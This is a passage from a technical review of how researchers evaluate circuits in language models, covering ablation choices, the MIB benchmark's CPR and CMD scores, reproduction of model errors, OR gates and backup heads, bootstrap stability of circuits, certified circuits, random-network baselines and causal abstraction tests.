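These results don't refute Gao and colleagues' own circuits. The replication mostly set ablated nodes to zero instead of their averages, because this gave smaller circuits. Using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but the one for the pronoun task would have had about 100 nodes. The bracket circuit also passed a generalisation test much like the one the IOI circuits failed. Gao and colleagues say that ablating nodes to their averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness.

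Some of the circuits may also be small partly because a transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size before producing its output. Pruning makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling amplifies whatever is left, and a few nodes that had a slight influence in the full model can then determine the answer. Fixing the scale at the full model's values made the circuits much larger. On the IOI task, it made them generalise better in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one, so the rescaling can't be the only problem. The replication attributed the problems to the pruning method and left open whether sparse training itself is a good idea. It recommended checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits when the pruning method must also be faithful.

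## Which interventions can decide between two circuits?

The pronoun circuit in the sparse models would have been about ten times larger if the researchers had set ablated nodes to their average values instead of zero. Before using an ablation to choose between two circuits, researchers need to know what the ablation removes and what result to expect if each circuit is correct.

### The ablation is part of the question

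Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that researchers make when they score a circuit:

- the size of the units, such as heads or neurons
- whether to ablate nodes, single edges or whole paths
- the replacement value, which can be zero, noise, an average or the value from another prompt
- whether to ablate at every token or only at the tokens the circuit specifies
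- whether to start from a clean prompt and remove information, or start from a corrupted prompt and restore it
- whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it

They looked at seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

The IOI circuit's score depends heavily on how the ablation is done. Wang and colleagues reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference between the two names. Miller and colleagues tried other reasonable settings and got scores above 100% and below 0%. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score. Using values from other prompts instead of averages lowered it, and so did ablating at every token.

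Even the order of the arithmetic changed the percentage of the model's logit difference that the circuit recovered. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2.5 / 2.5, or 100%. Taking the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. The 100% is misleading because the circuit didn't match the model on either prompt. The real IOI circuit also matched the model fairly well on average but was far off on many individual prompts.

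Miller and colleagues also examined the Tracr model that calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". Its attention head uses each token's position, which it reads directly from the input. The positions are the same in every prompt, so replacing them with values from another prompt changes nothing, and the edge from the input to the head looks unnecessary. Setting the positions to zero removes the information the head uses, which makes the edge essential. Conmy and colleagues had run three search methods that ablate with values from other prompts, but had scored them against the circuit that zero ablation requires, which none of them fully recovered. When Miller and colleagues scored edge-based versions of the methods against the circuit for the matching ablation, all three got perfect scores.

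Neither circuit is wrong, because they explain different things. On the IOI task, zero ablation tests how the model produces the right name, including how it predicts that a name should come next. Replacing activations with their averages over similar sentences preserves whatever those sentences have in common, so it tests only how the model chooses between the names. Two circuits found with different ablations may therefore not conflict.

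### Twelve neurons that hardly vary

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* by Yavuz shows how much the results of two ablations can differ for the same neurons. The small open model Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options. For each question, Yavuz chose the 12 neurons whose removal hurt the answer most and measured the margin, the logit of the right option minus the logit of the wrong one.

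Setting the 12 neurons to zero cut the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. The margin also fell on reworded questions, and by 24% on ten new questions. By the usual standards, this is good evidence that the neurons help the model recall capitals.

Yavuz then replaced the neurons' values with their values from other capital questions, and the margin barely changed. Each neuron had nearly the same activation on every question. The activations were typically 2.53 in size and typically differed from the neuron's average on the other questions by only 0.12, so setting a neuron to zero changes it about 20 times more than swapping in a value from another question. The margin depends on these neurons being on, but there is no sign that they carry information about Paris or Stockholm.

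Comparing against random neurons could not have revealed this, because it only showed that the chosen neurons mattered more than most. Values from other questions are a better control when the claim is about what information a circuit holds, but they would be a poor control for the claim that the model needs these neurons to answer multiple-choice questions at all.

### All 4,096 subsets

Yavuz's second experiment used questions with two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to get from the film to Simba, then to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and patched in the values they had when the model answered only the first step. In 28 of 32 cases across three small models, the model then ranked the intermediate answer, such as Simba, above the correct one. Patching 12 random neurons never had this effect.

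Twelve neurons have 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test every subset. Changing the model's preference rarely required all twelve neurons. On the Lion King question, the smallest subset that changed the preference had four, seven or eight neurons, depending on the model. On other questions, one neuron was sometimes enough. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preference.

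Two mechanisms can produce this result, but so can a single sum, as in the earlier example of 100 edges, if the starting margin is small enough. If each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1 and the margin starts at 4, any five can reverse it, so two separate groups can each do so. If the margin starts at 8, reversing it takes nine neurons, and any two groups of nine share at least six.

The data broadly fit this explanation. Separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a starting margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 cases with a larger one. The neurons' effects were also mostly additive, with only 22 of 2,112 pairs having a joint effect clearly different from the sum of their separate effects. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs a new test. The 12 neurons were also partly chosen for their individual effects, so the groups were less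 likely to include neurons that matter only in combination.

When Yavuz patched in values from an unrelated two-step question, the margin still typically fell by 85–92%, compared with 152–189% for values from the matching first step. Much of the patching effect may therefore come from disrupting the right answer rather than from giving the model information about Simba.

### A benchmark with two scores

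The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), makes methods easier to compare by fixing the intervention. Everything outside a circuit takes its value from a counterfactual prompt, which is a similar prompt supplied by the benchmark. The circuit part of MIB has four tasks:

- IOI
- addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits
- multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, with the answer stated in the prompt
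- multiple-choice science questions at school level, from a dataset called ARC

The language models in MIB are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. MIB uses only the combinations of model and task in which the model gets at least 75% of the answers right.

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, give MIB's definition of the faithfulness of a circuit C in a model N as

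f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference between the right answer and the answer to the counterfactual prompt, and ∅ is the empty circuit, with everything ablated. A method supplies circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model's components. MIB plots f against size and calculates two scores:

- CPR (circuit performance ratio) = the area under the curve. Higher is better.
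- CMD (circuit–model distance) = the area between the curve and the line f = 1. Lower is better.

CPR and CMD can rank the same two circuits in opposite orders. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4 and the empty circuit has 0. A circuit with a difference of 4 has f = 1, and a circuit that leaves out the negative name movers might reach 8, giving f = 2. If f stayed the same at every circuit size, the first circuit would have a CPR of 1 and a perfect CMD of 0, while the second would have a better CPR of 2 and a worse CMD of 1. CPR is useful for finding the parts of the model that help with a task, but CMD is more relevant for explaining what the model does, including the parts that hurt its performance.

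In the first results, attribution methods and mask training did best. The 2025 shared task, an open competition run on MIB, then added eight circuit methods from three teams. These are some of the results on the IOI task:

| Method | CMD, GPT-2 | CMD, Qwen | CPR, GPT-2 | CPR, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 1.20 | 0.26 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 1.63 |
| Average of four methods' edge scores | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.43 | 1.88 |
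| EAP-IG, dropping edges with unstable effects | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.89 | 1.71 |
| Scoring whole paths instead of edges | 0.02 | 0.57 | 2.24 | 0.35 |

Arad and colleagues found that no method was clearly best. Averaging several methods gave the best CPR scores overall, and dropping edges whose effect changed sign between samples gave especially good CMD scores. But most CMD scores on this task are so close to zero that a difference of 0.01 is weak evidence that one method is better. The teams also left many combinations of model and task untested, and nobody compared how much computation the methods needed.

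In the table, the averaging method has an average faithfulness of 2.43 and a CMD of 0.03 on the same model and task. That faithfulness implies a CMD of at least 1.43, so the method must have produced different circuits for the two scores, probably by keeping helpful edges for CPR and influential edges of either sign for CMD. The circuit it finds for a behaviour therefore depends on what the researchers want the circuit for.

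MIB also includes a network from InterpBench with a planted circuit. A version of EAP that ablates with averages found that circuit better than EAP-IG did (0.78 against 0.71, where higher is better), but its CMD on the IOI task in GPT-2 was much worse (0.29 against 0.03). One likely reason is that it searched with averages while MIB tested it with counterfactual values. Miller and colleagues had warned about this kind of mismatch.

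### Circuits that are right when the model is wrong

Both MIB scores average over prompts, most of which the model gets right. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) checked whether circuits also reproduce the model's mistakes. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts. A circuit that always chose the right name would agree with the model on more than 99% of these prompts without reproducing any of its errors.

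The researchers tested the original IOI circuit and three that software had found:

| Circuit | Faithfulness (averages) | Errors reproduced | Faithfulness (other prompts' values) | Errors reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 26 heads | 0.956 | 15.2% | 0.644 | 40.6% |
| ACDC, 402 edges | 1.167 | 11.8% | 0.887 | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 41.7% | 0.905 | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 edges | 1.486 | 11.4% | 1.002 | 17.6% |

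With averages, the circuits agreed with at least 97.3% of the model's correct answers. Choosing between the two names by coin flip would reproduce half of the model's errors, and only one result in the table is better than that. The original circuit reproduced more errors with the ablation that gave it a lower faithfulness score, though it also agreed with fewer of the correct answers (91.2%). The Edge Pruning circuit had an almost perfect faithfulness of 1.002 but reproduced 17.6% of the errors.

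Many errors might have been decided by such small margins that any small change would reverse them. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared the errors with correct answers that the model had chosen by similar margins. This removed most or all of the gap on some of the science questions, but a gap remained for every circuit on the IOI task. Giving errors half the weight in ACDC's search raised the share of errors it reproduced from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

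Zhang and colleagues got better results by searching for heads missing from the original circuit and restoring 63 combinations of a head and a token position. On new prompts, the larger circuit reproduced 75.1% of the model's errors, up from 14.2%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of the same kind reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors, and shifting the original circuit's output towards the repeated name reproduced 20.4%.

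The additions also gave some idea of why the model goes wrong. Some of the restored heads carry information about the object in the sentence, such as the bone in "gave a bone to". This information changes how the S-inhibition heads work, so the name movers copy the wrong name. When the researchers replaced the object information in these heads with information from "gave a snack to", the circuit returned to the right name in 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors.

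Comparing errors is therefore a good way to find a difference between two circuits that both do the task. But the search had rewarded the larger circuit for reproducing errors, and its many additions make it much harder to read. Zhang and colleagues consider matching the errors necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation. Agreement on errors is also not always low. On a task about completing Python documentation, an EAP-IG circuit reproduced 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the correct answers.

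### Why removing one part can show nothing

Ablation can also miss parts that matter. Suppose two heads, A₁ and A₂, feed into a later node. Write 1 for a head that is working and 0 for one that researchers have ablated. If the later node needs both heads, it acts like an AND gate, and if either head is enough, it acts like an OR gate:

| A₁ | A₂ | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
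| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most circuit searches start in the top row, with everything working, and remove one part at a time. Researchers call this noising. Removing one input changes the output of the AND gate but not of the OR gate, so neither input to the OR gate seems to matter. Denoising starts in the bottom row, with a corrupted prompt, and restores one part at a time. Restoring either input switches on the OR gate but doesn't change the output of the AND gate.

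*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) compares the OR gate to two people who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, but it would be odd to conclude that neither rock broke it. In causal discovery, two paths whose effects cancel also hide real causes, but blocking either path reveals the other's effect, whereas an OR gate's output changes only when both inputs are removed.

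#### Backup heads and the hydra effect

The backup name movers in the IOI circuit are a variation on this, since ablating them alone reveals almost nothing. Mueller compares the situation to two rocks thrown at a bottle, where one arrives first and the other would have hit it a moment later. Backups are easier to find than two heads that are always active, because researchers can remove the known parts and see what takes over.

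McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured this kind of repair in a language model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts about facts. They compared two quantities for each layer:

- the direct effect, which is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's top answer
- the total effect, which is how much that logit changes when researchers ablate the layer and let later layers respond

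For most layers and prompts, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct contribution to the logit, even though an ablation could also disrupt later layers. When an attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer often contributed more, and some late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit, so ablating a layer that adds 1 to the logit lowers it by only about 0.3.

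Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation because their model was trained without dropout. They don't know what causes the effect.

#### Circuits with half an OR gate

A search for a small, faithful circuit can keep one input to each OR gate and drop the rest. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, therefore run each search in both directions and sort the edges by the results:

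- An edge that matters only in noising belongs to an AND gate.
- An edge that matters only in denoising belongs to an OR gate.
- An edge that matters in both belongs to an "ADDER" gate, where each input adds its own contribution.

The researchers tried this with ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning on GPT-2 small. Removing one edge from an OR gate changed the output little, while removing two changed it more. The first result is almost guaranteed, because they had defined OR edges as ones that noising doesn't find. The effect of removing two edges is better evidence that the gates are real. In the IOI circuit, the inputs to an OR gate also nearly always came from heads with the same function, while AND gates combined heads with different functions.

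Searching in both directions produced circuits about as faithful as those found by noising alone. Removing the new circuits from the model did more damage than removing noising-only circuits of the same size, so they had missed less of what the model uses. They were also more stable across random seeds. On the IOI task, two Edge Pruning circuits with 5,000 edges from different seeds differed in about 510 fewer edges than with noising alone.

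Sorting edges into gate types is still rough. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising one, some ADDER edges will look like AND edges, so Chen, Zhu and colleagues keep the two circuits about the same size. The method also has no category for other relationships, such as XOR. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet shown a true OR gate, with both inputs active at once, in a large language model, and that most parallel effects are probably additive. The experiments on GPT-2 small are evidence for OR gates, but only in a small model.

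### Interventions on which two circuits disagree

A discriminating intervention is one for which two circuits predict different results. Many common interventions fail this test. Take three nodes and two rival circuits:

- Chain: A → B → C, with B = 2A and C = 3B
- Fork: A → B and A → C, with B = 2A and C = 6A

The table shows the value of C that each circuit predicts:

| Intervention | Chain | Fork |
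|---|---|---|
| None, with A = 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Set A to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set A to 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Keep A at 1 and set B to 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Keep A at 1 and give B its value from a prompt where A = 2 | 12 | 6 |
| Set A to 0 and hold B at 2 | 6 | 0 |

Researchers can separate the two circuits by changing B while keeping A the same, but not by changing A alone, however many prompts they use. Giving B a value from another prompt is usually safer than setting it to zero, because the network then stays close to states it normally reaches. The neurons that Yavuz set to zero illustrate the risk of moving the network away from those states.

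In a real network both routes usually exist, so the truth may lie between the two circuits. Let w be the share of C that comes through B:

C = 3wB + 6(1 − w)A

Let w be the share of A's effect on C that passes through B, so w is 1 in the chain and 0 in the fork. With A at 1, setting B to zero leaves C at 6(1 − w). If researchers then measure C at 4.5, w is 0.25, which means the chain leaves out an important direct route from A to C and the fork leaves out an important route through B.

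Repair can make this calculation misleading. Suppose the chain is correct, but a backup head restores 70% of C when B is missing. Setting B to zero then leaves C at 4.2, closer to the fork's prediction of 6 than to the chain's 0. To avoid this, researchers can hold every other part of the network at its original value while they change B, as in McGrath and colleagues' direct effect. The backup then cannot respond, so C falls to 0.

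The two routes can also combine like the inputs to a gate. To find out, researchers have to switch off each route separately and then both together:

| Route through B | Direct route from A | Chain | Fork | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Off | On | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| On | Off | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Off | Off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Switching off only the route through B separates the chain from the fork, but it doesn't separate the chain from an AND gate or the fork from an OR gate. Switching off only the direct route separates both of those pairs. The last row, where all five columns agree, checks for another route that all five leave out. The number of combinations doubles with each added route, so when there are many routes researchers can test only a few combinations, and it makes sense to start with those for which the rival circuits'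 predictions differ most.

It also matters where researchers measure an intervention's effect. Mueller re-examined a published circuit from Pythia 70M in which a feature that continues number sequences seemed to have no earlier features leading to it. The search had kept only parts that affected the model's final answer. When Mueller measured effects on the feature itself, a chain appeared, from features for single numbers to features for lists of numbers and then to features for increasing sequences. If two circuits differ in how the model computes an intermediate feature, measuring only the final answer may miss the difference.

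An intervention can decide between two circuits only if both predict its result. A list of edges isn't enough for a prediction, so researchers also have to specify what each node computes and what the parts outside the circuit are doing. If the circuits are made of different units, such as neurons and transcoder features, the intervention has to be one that can be described in terms of either. One example is Lange and colleagues' test of cutting the connection between two layers, which doesn't depend on how researchers divide the layers into units.

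## How can one tell a real disagreement from noise?

Before looking for an intervention that separates two circuits, researchers should check that the circuits differ more than those from two runs of the same method would. Most search methods score each edge on a sample of prompts and combine the scores, so a different sample could have produced a different circuit.

Take two edges and four prompts, and suppose the circuit has room for only one edge:

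| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge X | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Edge Y | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2.25 |

The method chooses edge Y. Researchers can use the bootstrap to check how much this choice depends on the sample. They draw four prompts at random from the original four, allowing repeats, and run the method again. If they draw prompts 1, 1, 2 and 3, Y's average falls to 1 and the method chooses X. If they draw 2, 3, 4 and 4, Y's average rises to 3.5 and the method still chooses Y. After many draws, they know how often the method chooses each edge.

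### How far circuits move

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, applied the bootstrap to EAP-IG. They first measured each edge's effect on each prompt by exact patching, using the IOI task in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its average. When they estimated the effects with EAP, the standard deviation was often larger than the average, so the approximation adds further noise.

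They then resampled the prompts 100 times for each task and reran the whole search. They measured the overlap between each pair of circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. The average was 56%, but it varied widely:

| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 67% | 39% | 34% |
| Subject-verb agreement | 100% | 66% | 69% |
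| Greater-Than | not reported | 42% | 33% |

The circuit with the perfect score had only one edge, which makes the score less impressive. Some of the low scores come from circuits that didn't work. On IOI, the Llama circuits' answers differed from the full model's on about two-thirds of prompts, and it isn't surprising that a search that can't find a good circuit fails differently each time. But the Greater-Than circuits' answers differed from the model's on only 21% of prompts, and those circuits were just as unstable.

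When the researchers generated new prompts instead of resampling the old ones, the average overlap rose to 79%. This is odd, because the bootstrap is supposed to imitate drawing new prompts. The Llama 3.2 1B circuits for IOI also disagreed with the model on 15% of prompts instead of 66%. The two tests probably differed in something else, such as the number of prompts, so 56% shouldn't be taken as a general figure for EAP-IG.

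Changing the method's settings could matter more than changing the prompts. The researchers ran seven versions of EAP and EAP-IG on Greater-Than with the instruction-tuned Llama model. One version took the median score across prompts instead of the sum, and patched in values from corrupted prompts instead of averages. It found a circuit of 10 edges, while the most typical of the seven circuits had 28. The two circuits overlapped by 8.6%, which works out to three shared edges.

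### Comparing a method with itself

Suppose two methods each return 100 edges, and their circuits overlap by 40%. Whether this is a real disagreement depends on how much each method's circuits overlap with one another across resamples:

| Comparison | Overlap | Shared edges out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One method with the other | 40% | 57 |
| Each method with itself, if it is unstable | 45% | 62 |
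| Each method with itself, if it is stable | 90% | 95 |

Suppose switching methods replaces 43 edges in a circuit. If each method's circuits overlap by 45% between samples of prompts, a new sample alone replaces 38 edges, so the researchers have found little disagreement between the methods. If each method's circuits overlap by 90%, a new sample replaces five edges, so most of the difference between the methods is real.

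Researchers comparing the two methods should run each on a different resample. If both ran on the same resample, their results would share its peculiarities and look more alike than they should. In the Pythia copying study, the repeated searches within one word-frequency band were a baseline of this kind.

Noise can also hide a real disagreement. If one method includes an edge in 95 of 100 resamples and the other includes it in 5, they disagree about that edge, even if the rest of their circuits vary between resamples. Counting how often each method includes each edge is therefore more informative than a single overlap score.

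The amount of noise depends heavily on the units that make up the circuit. Li and Subramani found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, then collected the units that appeared in at least half of them. This common set typically covered 89% of a single prompt's EAP-IG circuit when the units were heads and MLPs, but 4% when they were neurons. Two neuron circuits found on a handful of prompts could therefore differ a great deal without any disagreement about the mechanism.

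The coarse circuits, made of heads and MLPs, contained much the same MLPs for every task, which may simply be why they are stable. Ablating a task's own coarse circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's. Neuron circuits were far more specific to their tasks, since ablating a task's own neurons did much more damage than ablating another task's.

### What counts as a match

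The Jaccard index can be very low even when one circuit contains the other. In Llama 3.2 1B, one method that Méloux, Portet and Peyrard tried on IOI returned a circuit with 448 edges, while the typical circuit had seven. Their Jaccard index was 1.6%, which is possible only if all seven edges were among the 448. In such cases, researchers should also report what share of the smaller circuit is in the larger one.

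The order in which software lists attention heads can affect how similar two circuits appear. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to choose the next step in simple logic proofs. They compared an ordinary model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero, ranking each model's 1,024 heads by how many of the circuit's connections ran through them. On average, the two top-ten lists shared about eight heads, or 67% of all the heads that appeared on either list.

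But many heads had the same number of connections, and the software had broken ties by taking heads in numerical order. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 2.8%, or about half a head. If the same 50 heads tied for the ten places in both models, for example, numerical order would pick the same ten both times, while random choice would pick an average of two heads in common.

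The 2.8% doesn't show that the models use different heads either, since random tie-breaking would also produce different lists for the same model. With so many ties, a list of ten heads contains little information about which heads matter.

Sheng and Fu also sorted connections into groups by features such as their layer and the types of parts they join, then compared the groups. The two models' top ten groups overlapped by 16.3%, which was not clearly above the 15.5% from choosing groups at random, with higher-scoring groups more likely to be chosen. When Sheng and Fu repeated the search on a single model, the overlap was 78–80%, but the random baseline was 75–77%, presumably because there were few groups to choose from. The order of the groups did agree better than chance.

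An overlap score therefore needs a random baseline, just as precision does in causal discovery.

### A guarantee against changes to the prompts

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turned resampling into a mathematical guarantee. Their procedure works with any search method:

1. Delete each prompt with probability p.
2. Run the search on the prompts that are left.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each edge appears in the circuit.
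4. Include an edge if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs, and exclude it if it is absent from more than τ. Otherwise, make no decision and leave it out of the certified circuit.

The number of changed prompts that the guarantee covers is

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down

For IOI, Anani and colleagues used p = 0.95 and τ = 0.9, which gives r = 9. A changed prompt can affect a run only if it is not deleted. All nine changed prompts are deleted in 0.95⁹, or 63%, of runs, so they can affect at most 37%. An edge that appeared in more than 90% of runs would therefore still appear in more than 53%.

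According to the theorem, we can be 99.9% confident that the decision about every certified edge stays the same if someone adds, removes or replaces up to r prompts. The proof supports a slightly weaker claim, that most runs would still include the edge. It doesn't show that more than 90% would, so the edge could lose its certificate and drop out of the circuit.

The guarantee covers only changes to the prompts, for one search method with fixed settings. If two methods produced certified circuits that disagreed, that would be good evidence that the disagreement doesn't come from a few unusual prompts. It would not show which circuit is right, because even a method that ignored the prompts and always returned the same edges would be perfectly stable.

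Guaranteeing a circuit against many changes also requires running each search on very little data. For Greater-Than, the researchers certified a circuit against 50 changes by setting p to 0.99. With 100 prompts, each run would see one on average, and about 37% of runs would see none unless the procedure redrew empty samples.

Leaving out unstable edges also produced a smaller accurate circuit. On IOI, the certified circuit was right on every test prompt with 13% of the model's edges, while the ordinary EAP-IG circuit needed 30%. The certified circuit still has about 4,200 edges, so a stable circuit may be too large for people to read.

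### Finding circuits in random networks

A stable result can still be a false positive. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to track the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. To guard against similar mistakes in interpretability, Méloux and colleagues turn their random-network check into a statistical test with the p-value

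p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the real one) / (1 + number of random networks)

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05.

One study compared probes on BERT, an older language model, with probes on 100 random networks. Probes are simple classifiers trained to detect a property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer of the random networks. A random network still gives different words different activations, so a probe can learn to recognise words like "awful" even if the network has learned nothing about sentiment. In a similar test on parts of speech, only probes on BERT's middle layers did better than those on the random networks.

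When the test is applied to circuits, faithfulness scores like MIB's can be unreliable. They divide by the gap between the full model and the fully ablated one, which is close to zero in a random network, so the score can take almost any value. Researchers could instead compare how accurately the circuits do the task.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) introduced statistical tests of whether an individual circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised in the circuit, and whether the circuit is minimal. Of the six published circuits tested, those that people had built into a model met the criteria, while those found in trained transformers met them to varying degrees. Such tests can reject a bad circuit, but they start from a circuit that has already been found, so they can't show whether another sample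 of prompts would have produced a different one.

The large number of learned features creates more opportunities for false positives. If a sparse autoencoder has 32,000 features and none is related to sentiment, about 1,600 will pass a test at the 5% level. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) tried to control this by making a fake copy of each of 512 very active features from Pythia 70M. The copies were meant to have the same correlations as the originals but no connection of their own to the sentiment labels. A feature passed only if it was sufficiently more useful than its copy for predicting sentiment. Of the 512 features, 129 passed at a threshold meant to keep the expected share of false discoveries below 10%.

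Enkhbayar concludes that the other three-quarters of the features carry no relevant signal, but a feature can fail the test just because its signal is weak. The copies also rely on features following a bell curve, but many sparse autoencoder features are zero most of the time.

The features can also change with the random seed, as most did when Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained their transcoders. The features in a circuit may be more stable than the rest, since researchers choose them for their influence. Still, anyone comparing circuits from two kinds of transcoder should first compare two transcoders of the same kind with different seeds, to avoid mistaking an effect of the seed for a difference between the methods.

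### Prompts that use different mechanisms

Two methods can also disagree because the prompts don't all use the same mechanism. Suppose a model uses edge A on six prompts and edge B on four:

| | Score on six prompts | Score on four prompts | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge A | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Edge B | 0 | 2 | 0.8 | 0 |

A method that averages the scores ranks B first, while one that takes the median ranks A first. Each ranking is correct for some of the prompts, and adding more prompts in the same proportions won't resolve the disagreement.

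A mixture of mechanisms can also make a single method unstable. If A and B have nearly equal averages, small changes in the sample will switch the circuit the method finds from one to the other. In GPT-2 small, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard found that the overlap scores sometimes clustered around several values, as if the search were switching between distinct circuits. They took this as a sign that several circuits fit equally well, but a mixture could produce the same pattern.

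*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* also reports where the edges came from in its mixed-task circuits, which were faithful to both tasks. In a mixture of arithmetic problems and questions about which object is in which box, nearly all the edges came from the circuits found on each task alone:

- 28% were in both
- 15% were only in the arithmetic circuit
- 55% were only in the box circuit
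- 2% were in neither

The mixed circuit was therefore mostly a combination of two others, but its high faithfulness gave no sign of this.

The researchers also looked for the same problem within single tasks. They made 32 variants of four tasks, such as IOI sentences with three names instead of two, and tested whether each variant's circuit also worked on related variants. They counted a transfer as failed only if the loss of faithfulness exceeded bootstrap noise. Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 had circuits that transferred in both directions, 86 in only one and seven in neither. In one model, the circuit for questions about the first object in the prompt had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

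Edge overlap was a poor predictor of whether circuits would transfer. Median overlap was 54% for pairs that transferred both ways, 55% for those that transferred one way and 45% for those that transferred neither way.

To separate mixed prompts, the researchers grouped those with similar edge scores and found a circuit for each group. They compared this with random grouping, because any split of the data will produce somewhat different circuits. Grouping by score produced clearly separate circuits for four of the seven pairs that didn't transfer in either direction, while random grouping produced a boundary for two. For the other pairs, grouping by score was not consistently better than random grouping. The method can therefore suggest where a prompt set might be mixed, but it picks out only the clearest mixtures.

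When two search methods disagree, researchers could run both on each group separately. If the circuits match within every group, the methods probably weighted the same mechanisms differently.

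## Do the tests of what a circuit computes agree with one another?

When two search methods find the same circuit, researchers still have to work out what its parts compute. They usually propose an algorithm, match its steps to parts of the network, and test the match with interventions. There are several such tests, and the same algorithm can pass one and fail another.

### Three tests on one sum

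Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. A researcher thinks it first computes p = a + b, stores the result in a part called H, and then adds c. This algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if there is a way to translate activations into the algorithm's values so that intervening on the network and then translating gives the same values as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm.

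The most common test uses interchange interventions, like those in the training of the InterpBench models. Take (1, 2, 3) as the base input and (4, 5, 9) as the source. In the algorithm, p is 9 on the source, so putting that value into the base run gives 9 + 3 = 12. The researcher then copies H's activation from the source run into the base run. The network's output depends on what H really carries:

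| What H carries | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| a + b | 12 |
| a | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| b + c | 1 + 14 = 15 |
| Nothing that the output uses | 6 |

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

Causal scrubbing, a test from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, swaps activations only in ways that should leave the output unchanged if the hypothesis is right. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (0, 3, 7) have the same a + b, so copying H's activation from the second run into the first should leave the output at 6. If H carries only a, the output falls to 5. The rest of the network should supply only c, so its activations can come from a third input with the same c, such as (8, 1, 3). Causal scrubbing allows such mixtures by giving every path through the network its own copy of the input.

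Causal scrubbing then compares the average output before and after the swaps, which can hide errors. If H carries only a, the reverse swap raises the output for (0, 3, 7) from 10 to 11. The two errors cancel, so the average stays at 8. Researchers usually apply causal scrubbing to the model's loss instead. With a squared-error loss, both errors would count against the hypothesis.

The third test, locally consistent abstractions, checks one step at a time. It learns a translation from H's activation to p, then checks that the translated value equals a + b and that the output equals this value plus c.

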